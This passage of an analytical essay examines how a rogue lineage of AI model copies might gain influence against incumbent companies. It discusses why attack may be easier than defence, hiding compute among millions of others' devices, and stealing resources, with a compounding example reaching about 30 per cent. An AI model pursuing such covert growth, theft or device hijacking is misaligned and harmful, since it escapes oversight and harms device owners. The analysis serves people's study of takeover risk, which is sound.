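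This argument is about shares of influence, not damage. A group with a thousandth of a country's wealth is unlikely to take over the government, but it can still blow up a bridge. Christiano also presented the idea as an assumption to examine and listed ways it could fail.

Attack may be easier than defence, because a defender has to protect every important system all the time, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The incumbents can't restore the balance by attacking in the same way, because the two sides have different things to lose. The incumbents' data centres are large and hard to hide, while a lineage's machines may be scattered among millions of others, most of which belong to people the incumbents don't want to harm. People also need food, power and hospitals to survive, and of these, copies of a model need only power.

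A rogue lineage can also take resources from others. Christiano's argument works best when each side grows by investing what it has, because a large lead then tends to last. Donald Hobson's reply to Xu and Shulman, that companies can lose assets to sabotage or theft, applies here too. Suppose a lineage begins with a thousandth of all resources and steals enough to increase its share by 10 per cent a month. After five years, it would have about 30 per cent of all resources. The incumbents could copy the strategy only by stealing from the lineage, which is hard to find and has almost nothing for most of that time. A real thief probably couldn't keep up such growth unnoticed, but the incumbents' large initial share doesn't protect them unless they notice the theft and stop it.

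Incumbents also can't lawfully copy some of a rogue lineage's strategies. A company can't hijack a million devices to keep a lineage from getting them first, and it usually can't repair them without their owners' permission. The closest lawful equivalent is to look for the same weaknesses and publish fixes. That works well for systems whose owners install updates, but the company's better model makes little difference for the rest.
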